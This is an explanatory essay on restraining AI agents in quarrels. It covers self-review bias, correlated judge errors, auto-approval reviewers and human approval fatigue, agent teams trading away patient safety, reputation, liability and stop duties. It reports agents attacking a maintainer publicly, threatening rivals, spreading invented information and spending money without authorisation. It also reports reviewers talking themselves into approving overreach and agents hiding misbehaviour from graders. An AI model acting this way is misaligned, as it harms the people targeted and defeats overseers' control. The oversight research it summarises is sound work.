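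Models tended to rate an action as safer and more correct when it appeared in their own part of the conversation. In one test, hidden instructions led a model to write insecure code, and the model was five times as likely to approve that code in the same conversation as in a new one. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and 0 in the original one. With ordinary code, a model rated a working change above a faulty one 99% of the time in a new conversation, but 89% of the time when it judged its code in the same reply that produced it.

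Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias. Telling a model "you wrote this" didn't produce the bias, so the cause seems to be where the action appears in the conversation. The bias was strongest when the model had just produced the action itself, so a developer who tests a reviewer on a fixed set of examples it didn't produce will tend to overrate it. A simple remedy is for the harness to paste the draft into a new conversation.

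If Tom's agent reviews its reply in the original conversation, Dana's criticism and the order to defend the report are still in its context, so it may well approve the draft. In a new conversation, the same model would probably notice the insult and might ask whether Dana's remark was private. It couldn't learn about the wrong spreadsheet or the lunch from the draft alone. Giving it the whole email thread would help with the spreadsheet but would also put the quarrel back into its context.

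### A second copy, or a different model

A new conversation doesn't change the model, and copies of a model behave very similarly. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once and asked them to build a game, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a code project) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had suggested a subject. Copies with similar contexts make similar choices, including bad ones, so a copy reviewing a draft is likely to overlook much of what its author overlooked. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because their contexts will differ.

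Different models also share many mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged about 1,000 items with known answers, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, this should have happened less than once. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is roughly

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n is 9/4.128, or 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because n can never exceed 1/r, which is about 2.6.

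*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a weaker correlation in a panel of ten judges, which was worth about 3.5 independent ones. Switching to another family of models or style of prompt didn't remove the shared errors. A judge is particularly poor at catching errors it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models used as judges overrated weaker models, especially ones from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they agreed with it.

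These panels judged answers rather than insults. Models probably disagree less about whether a message is rude than about whether a claim in it is true, so shared errors may matter more for the third fault in Tom's draft than for the first.

A reviewer can also do better with less information. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, can have a second model approve its actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain hidden instructions. When Anthropic included this material, the reviewer was worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

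The review has two stages. A quick yes-or-no check blocks 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower check then reasons step by step about whatever the first one blocked. The second check cuts false alarms to 0.4%, but raises the share of overreaching actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%, a figure based on only 52 real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Reasoning sometimes justified the wrong decision, as it did in the games with long histories.

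A second model that saw only Tom's instructions and the draft could point out that he had asked for a defence of the report, not an account of Dana's workload. With access to his mailbox, it might also find the wrong spreadsheet, but neither it nor the agent that wrote the draft could find out about the lunch. If both search for "Dana" and "error", they may both count four email threads without checking who caused each mistake.

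### Putting one agent in charge of the outcome

Adding reviewers to a team of agents doesn't necessarily make the team more careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers on the same tasks. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average, but it couldn't do both.

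The teams tended to give up more safety than the single agents. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases the software caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two less capable models. On a second task, writing a program that recommends news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so a more capable model doesn't reliably make a team safer or less safe.

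Srinivasan and colleagues tried having the programmers review one another's work, having the manager review it, and giving each programmer a separate reviewer. They tested each arrangement with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None reliably closed the gap, and neither did a group chat. In the most reliable arrangement, the manager wrote a safety document before dividing up the work, and one programmer took charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change anybody's code. On the sepsis task, naming a safety lead without the document worked well for three of the five models.

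The main problem seems to have been that no agent treated the finished system as its responsibility. Agents in teams tested the whole system less often than agents working alone, and were less likely to try to fix it when they found that it would harm patients. Averaged across the models, software by a single agent caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than software by a team. After the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the system, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This is a correlation, based on transcripts labelled by another Claude model, and these factors explained much less of the gap on the news task. All the agents were Claude models.

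A quarrel can get past its reviewers in much the same way as software for hospitals. Each message in Tom and Dana's first email thread was only somewhat harsher than the one before, so a reviewer who saw them one at a time might have approved all four. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action. A reviewer responsible for how the dispute ends would have a reason to read the whole thread. If it could also rewrite the reply, it could thank Dana for checking the figures and offer to go through them with her, whereas an ordinary reviewer could only reject the draft.

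### People who approve everything

Only Tom knows about the lunch, so there is a strong case for asking him. But people who get many requests stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to take individual actions. Most of those actions are safe, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show a problem. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do object when they have something to judge.

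To measure attention directly, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through, the software replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

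The automated reviewer missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Requiring both to approve would therefore have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers would have caught about 17 of the 116 if they had done as well on these as on the rest, so people and the program seem to have trouble with some of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated reviewer the default. The testers also had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own files. But low stakes alone seem unlikely to explain why testers did so much worse later in a session.

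Holding the $50,000 payment that Tom's agent was about to make costs $100 and saves $500 on average if the reviewer catches half of all mistakes. At the testers' overall catch rate, it saves $136, slightly more than it costs. At their rate after 50 requests, it saves $50, so the operator would do better not to ask.

Fatigue also causes harm outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak review by users had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, usually to avoid answering hundreds of requests. In 31 cases the request didn't show what the command would do to the files. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most requests in current products show only the raw command on a single line, so even a careful person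 can't judge much from them.

A high approval rate is also weak evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who work on software, points out that repeated approvals may come from habit, tiredness or a deadline. Refusing can be unrewarding too. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

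The obvious response is to ask people less often and show them more each time. *Running auto mode in production*, from Anthropic, describes an engineer who lets the automated reviewer handle all his own coding, but when the agent reviews another team's code on his behalf, he reads each review before it goes out. This is a sensible division where quarrels are the concern, because messages to other people are a small share of what a coding agent does, they are easier to read than commands, and the sender can't take them back.

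Tom could catch all four faults in the draft if he read it properly. But Dana has criticised him, and on a bad day he might enjoy the reply and send it, as most Twitter users sent theirs, or tell the agent to stop asking, as the matplotlib agent's operator did. A colleague outside the dispute would judge the insult better. She wouldn't know about the lunch, but she could ask Tom whether he had spoken to Dana.

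The reviewer needs more than an "Allow" button. The request could show the full reply, along with warnings that it will appear on a public forum under Tom's name, that it repeats a remark from a private email, and that one of the four errors may have been his. Like a rule in Post Guidance, these warnings point to faults that the reviewer can fix.

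## Combining the restraints, and who would install them

Tom can read warnings about a draft only if something holds the draft until he gets to them, so review depends on delay. Other restraints interfere with each other. Researchers have mostly tested each restraint on agents separately, so the case for or against combining them rests largely on how each one works.

### Pairs that help and pairs that clash

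| Pair | How they can help each other | How they can clash |
|---|---|---|
| Delay and review | A hold gives the reviewer time to read | If nobody is reviewing, the hold only costs time |
| Delay and forgetting | An insult can drop out of the context before the agent writes again | An apology can drop out too |
| Delay and guilt | Complaints can raise the guilt value before the next message goes out | If the value falls with time, an agent can wait it out |
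| Forgetting and reputation | A score can last after the wording has gone | Deleting the record clears repeat offenders |
| Forgetting and review | A reviewer that hasn't read the quarrel isn't caught up in it | It can't see that this is the fourth harsh message in a row |
| Guilt and reputation | Partners can check a public count of offences | A public count gives an agent more reason to hide them |

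Delay can also protect reviewers from overwork. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, suggests limiting how many requests one person can review and slowing the agents down when their requests exceed that limit. A limit might have helped the tired testers in Anthropic's study, though they missed most dangerous commands even early on.

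Waiting alone doesn't change an agent's context, but memory decay during the wait would. In the runaway example of Richardson's equations, kl is 0.25 and ab is 0.16. Suppose one agent's reaction shrinks in proportion to w, the weight of the last provocation in its memory, so that kl becomes 0.25w. The quarrel becomes stable once w falls below 0.16/0.25, or 0.64. At the decay rate used in the simulated town, 0.5% an hour, that takes 89 hours. If the weight halves every hour, it takes 39 minutes.

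This ignores the lag a hold introduces, which can itself destabilise a quarrel. Memory weights also usually decide only which records the software retrieves, so an insult with a weight of 0.64 still reaches the model word for word. The harness would have to shorten the message as its weight falls, for instance by replacing it with a one-line summary and later deleting the summary.

### One dispute under two combinations

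Suppose Tom's and Dana's agents post to a channel that their whole team reads. At 10:00 Tom's agent writes that Dana's figures are wrong. Dana's agent finds that the error came from a spreadsheet Tom sent. It drafts a reply that says so and lists two of Tom's earlier mistakes.

In the first combination, each harness holds every reply for an hour and then sends it as written. Both agents have complete memories. Tom and Dana can look at held drafts, but nothing prompts them to. At 10:20 Tom's agent notices the wrong spreadsheet and drafts an apology with the right one attached. Dana's reply goes out at 11:00, and Tom's agent drafts an answer attacking her record. The apology goes out at 11:20 and the attack at 12:00, so Dana's agent has good reason to discount the apology.

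Under the second combination, the hold applies only to messages the whole team can read. Tom's agent sends the right spreadsheet privately at 10:20. When the hour is up, the harness discards the draft, shortens the 10:00 post to "Tom's agent says the figures don't match", adds anything new, and has the model write again. By 11:00 Dana's agent has a neutral summary and the correct file, and will probably write that it has updated the figures. A different model checks the new message in a new conversation and asks Dana only if it finds a fault.

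Dana's public reply takes an hour under either combination. The second does better mostly because news could reach the agent during the hold, and the agent wrote again after reading it. If Tom's agent had never found the spreadsheet, Dana's agent would still have had to say whose mistake it was, though perhaps without the list. If Tom's agent blames her every Monday, the one-line summary hides the pattern.

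### Keeping a score without the quarrel

A reputation would show the pattern, but it needs a lasting record. One solution is to keep scores and delete the transcripts. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated a series of deals while one of them secretly tried to prevent agreement. The agents scored one another after each negotiation. The scores carried over to the next negotiation but the transcripts did not, and the agents still identified the saboteur within a few negotiations.

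In one version, the software calculates trust as (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), where r and s are the good and bad evidence so far, and multiplies the old evidence by a forgetting factor after each game. With a factor of 0.9, agents detected the saboteur 91.0% of the time, compared with 89.8% with no forgetting and 86.5% with fast forgetting. The formula suggests why fast forgetting does worse. If each game adds one unit of evidence, a factor of 0.5 keeps the total from exceeding 2, so even a perfect partner scores at most 0.75 and the worst possible one at least 0.25. At 0.9 those limits are 0.92 and 0.08. The gain from mild forgetting is small and could be chance, but detection at least didn't get worse. The scores raised the rate of agreement, by up to 23 percentage points, only when the instructions told agents how to use them.

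*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes a shared store of ratings in which only new evidence strengthens a record. Unlike many agents' private memories, the store lets a grievance fade even if agents reread it.

An agent's record can also become outdated, because an operator can put a different model behind the same name. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that old evidence expire when this happens. That is fair to an agent that has improved, but it would also let an operator clear a bad record by switching models. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses having agents inherit their creator's reputation, which would close this loophole unless the creator can change names too.

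### Four places to put a restraint

Anyone can download and run an open model, and many people do so on their own computers. If agents built on these models can easily escape a restraint, it leaves many agents unrestrained.

| Where the restraint sits | Who can remove it | Does it bind agents built on open models? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | The developer, or anyone able to retrain the model | Only until somebody retrains them |
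| The harness | The operator, or the agent if it can edit its own files | Yes, if the operator leaves it in |
| The platform where the agent acts | The platform's owner | Yes, but only on that platform |
| The law | Legislatures and courts | Yes, if someone can find the operator |

Training is the easiest of these to undo in an open model. *The Memory Curse* retrained Mistral-7B to cooperate in nearly every round, and somebody else could retrain it to do the opposite. Shambaugh considers self-regulation by the major labs important but no help with open models on personal computers. Even without retraining, an operator can weaken a trained restraint with an instruction such as "Don't stand down", which appeared in the matplotlib agent's file.

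A harness rule works with any model, but the operator can delete it. A platform can impose a rule that operators can't delete, such as an hour's hold on every agent's public comments, but the agent may go elsewhere. Reid and colleagues describe AI Village, a long-running public experiment that banned OpenAI's o3 after it had spread invented information for months, and note that such a ban covers only the operator's own platform. The platform also has to know which users are agents. According to the National Law Review, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's agent had violated the rules for how software identifies itself to a website.

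### Why an operator might leave restraints out

The argument that operators will install too few restraints has four premises:

1. Restraints slow an agent down.
2. The operator bears that cost.
3. Much of the benefit goes to other people.
4. Operators weigh only their own costs and benefits.

Holds and human review slow an agent down, but not every restraint does. Checking a rule or replacing an insult with a summary takes only seconds. Fighting can also take longer than restraint, as it did for the agents on Anthropic's server. But a restrained agent can lose more than time if its opponents exploit it, as GPT-5.2's opponents did in Payne's open-ended crises.

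Who bears the burden of these restraints depends on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that all belong to one organisation, agents from several organisations under shared rules, and agents that meet in the open with no common authority. If Tom and Dana work for the same company, it bears the delay and also benefits from a shorter quarrel, so the second premise is not a problem. Under shared rules, a marketplace can delay everyone's messages equally, so no operator falls behind a rival. A careful operator bears the burden alone only when agents meet in the open.

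An obvious objection to the third premise is that agents' blunders can hurt their operators too. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) cites a report that OpenAI's Operator agent spent someone's money without authorisation. People need little persuading to guard against such losses. Quarrels also cost the operator something, because they use tokens. The matplotlib agent later wrote that its operator had told it to "not waste tokens arguing" with maintainers, though the comment was confused and also described the agent as having deployed itself. But tokens are cheap, and Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack writing a response, which cost the operator nothing.

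Whether the rule for holding an action favors a hold depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose a public post has a 5% chance of being a mistake, a hold catches half of mistakes, and each hold costs the operator $5. If a bad post does $1,000 of damage, the hold saves 0.5 × 0.05 × $1,000 = $25 on average, so it is worth having. If only $50 of that damage falls on the operator, the hold saves the operator just $1.25, and a self-interested operator will leave it out. This problem doesn't arise with a mistaken payment from the operator's own account, because the operator bears the whole loss.

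As for the fourth premise, Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint fails when agents draw on a shared resource, because those that hold back lose out to those that don't. Quarrels are different, since replying first rarely wins anything. Many operators probably never compare restraint with the alternative and just keep the settings their software came with. If so, a few harness makers could do a lot of good by turning restraints on by default, at least for operators who don't particularly want to fight.

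The argument is therefore strong for agents that deal with strangers in public and weak for payments or for disputes inside one company.

### Changing the agent or its surroundings

Some people would rather improve the agent's dispositions than constrain it with rules. A disposition stays with the agent wherever it is used, doesn't make the operator wait and, unlike a fixed hold, can treat different messages differently. The large improvement between Claude models on Anthropic's server suggests that this can work.

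Combining restraints is difficult because training one disposition can disturb another. Training Claude to resist exploitation helped produce an agent that threatened its rivals. Anderson adds that OpenAI partly attributes its agents' deference to one another during the Hugging Face attack to training them to work under a coordinating agent. If bad behaviour still earns high rewards, penalising it with another model as the grader may only teach agents to hide it. Anderson also warns that a group of agents can lack safety properties that each member has.

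Others would build reputation and recourse, meaning some way to complain and get redress, into the places where agents act. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model when reputation is enough to keep an agent honest if its owner can drop its name and start again. In simplified form, cheating pays if

G > (V₁ − V₀) + κ + S

G is the one-off gain from cheating, V₁ the future earnings of the present name, V₀ those of a new one, κ the cost of starting again, and S any deposit the cheat forfeits. Suppose an established name would earn $20,000, a new one would earn $18,000, and starting again costs $100. A cheat then loses $2,100, so cheating is profitable whenever the gain exceeds that amount. A $3,000 deposit raises the loss to $5,100. But deposits also make honest work more expensive, and a better reputation brings in more business, which increases the amount a cheat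 could steal.

New names are very easy to get at present. Reid and colleagues cite researchers who traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to about 17,000 people. Since January 2026 agents have also been able to register and rate one another on the Ethereum blockchain under a standard called ERC-8004. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found widespread manipulation of these ratings through fake identities, and *AgentValve* (2026) reports that the ratings rarely include evidence that the reviewer dealt with the agent. Even honest ratings may mislead, because language models that summarise them tend to give praise more weight than criticism.

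Recourse has a simpler limit, which is that some actions can't be undone. Reid and colleagues suggest cancellation periods for high-value deals, which would help if Tom's agent signed a bad contract, but not if it wrote an insult that the whole team had already read.

### Finding the operator

Shambaugh wants agents to identify themselves, and rules that let people trace an agent to its owner, make operators liable, and require platforms to enforce all this. He argues that reputation can't restrain an agent that people can edit, copy or abandon at will. The agent that attacked him kept its name and went on submitting code to other projects.

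That agent later objected to blaming operators, asking "What can an operator actually do to an autonomous agent" beyond adding a note to its prompt. But its operator could have switched it off, held its posts for approval or taken the attack down. Reid and colleagues observe that the threat of dismissal or liability doesn't deter an agent, which is a reason to hold the person who can do these things liable.

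Liability would work only if victims could find that person. In the example of the $1,000 post, suppose a traced operator has to pay for all the damage. The hold becomes worth its $5 cost once the operator's average loss exceeds $200, which requires tracing to succeed about one time in six. An operator who expects never to be found still has no reason to install it.

A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would cover part of this. Agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission before representing a user, and keep real-time records that the user can see (DLA Piper, 2026). The bill also provides for verifiable agent identities and for users to withdraw an agent's authority, but leaves open who is liable when an agent does something unauthorised (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The records needn't prevent forgetting, because making a memory harder to reach is different from deleting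 it (*Always-On Agents*, 2026). Someone who runs an open model anonymously at home could fail to register.

Americans for Responsible Innovation compares ordinary liability with two alternatives, immunity for companies that adopt safety measures and a scheme that compensates victims without establishing fault. Compensation could help someone like Shambaugh even if nobody found the operator, but it would do little to make operators careful unless those with worse records paid more into the scheme.

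### A duty to be stoppable

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) proposes that whoever controls a part of an agent should have to maintain the ability to stop the agent there. The six places to stop it are the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. Several firms may control these, and stopping the agent at one place stops it only partially. If the developer cuts off access to the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the operator blocks one tool, the program may find another.

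Current law requires little of this. Perez found binding stopping requirements in seven of 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Of those seven, only the EU's, South Korea's and Vietnam's apply to a system in operation. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, and requires users to suspend a system if they have reason to think it poses a risk. An agent that answers office email would probably not count as high-risk. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would apply only to developers above certain levels of computing power and revenue.

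Perez also studied 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. In 35 of those cases, a stop for an autonomous system was possible but absent, and 30 of the 35 lacked the technical means rather than the legal authority. This supports a duty to build the means to stop these systems, but only six of the 30 cases involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles and robots. Two language models did the initial coding, and Perez settled their disagreements about autonomous systems himself.

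A person who runs an open model on a home computer controls everything except chip manufacture and the electricity supply, so the duty would depend on finding that person. A stop command also has to come from someone entitled to give it. Otherwise anybody could shut down a rival's agent, much as Alex talked Ash into promising to leave its own server.

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Stopping the matplotlib agent immediately after its attack would have left the post online and prevented the apology.
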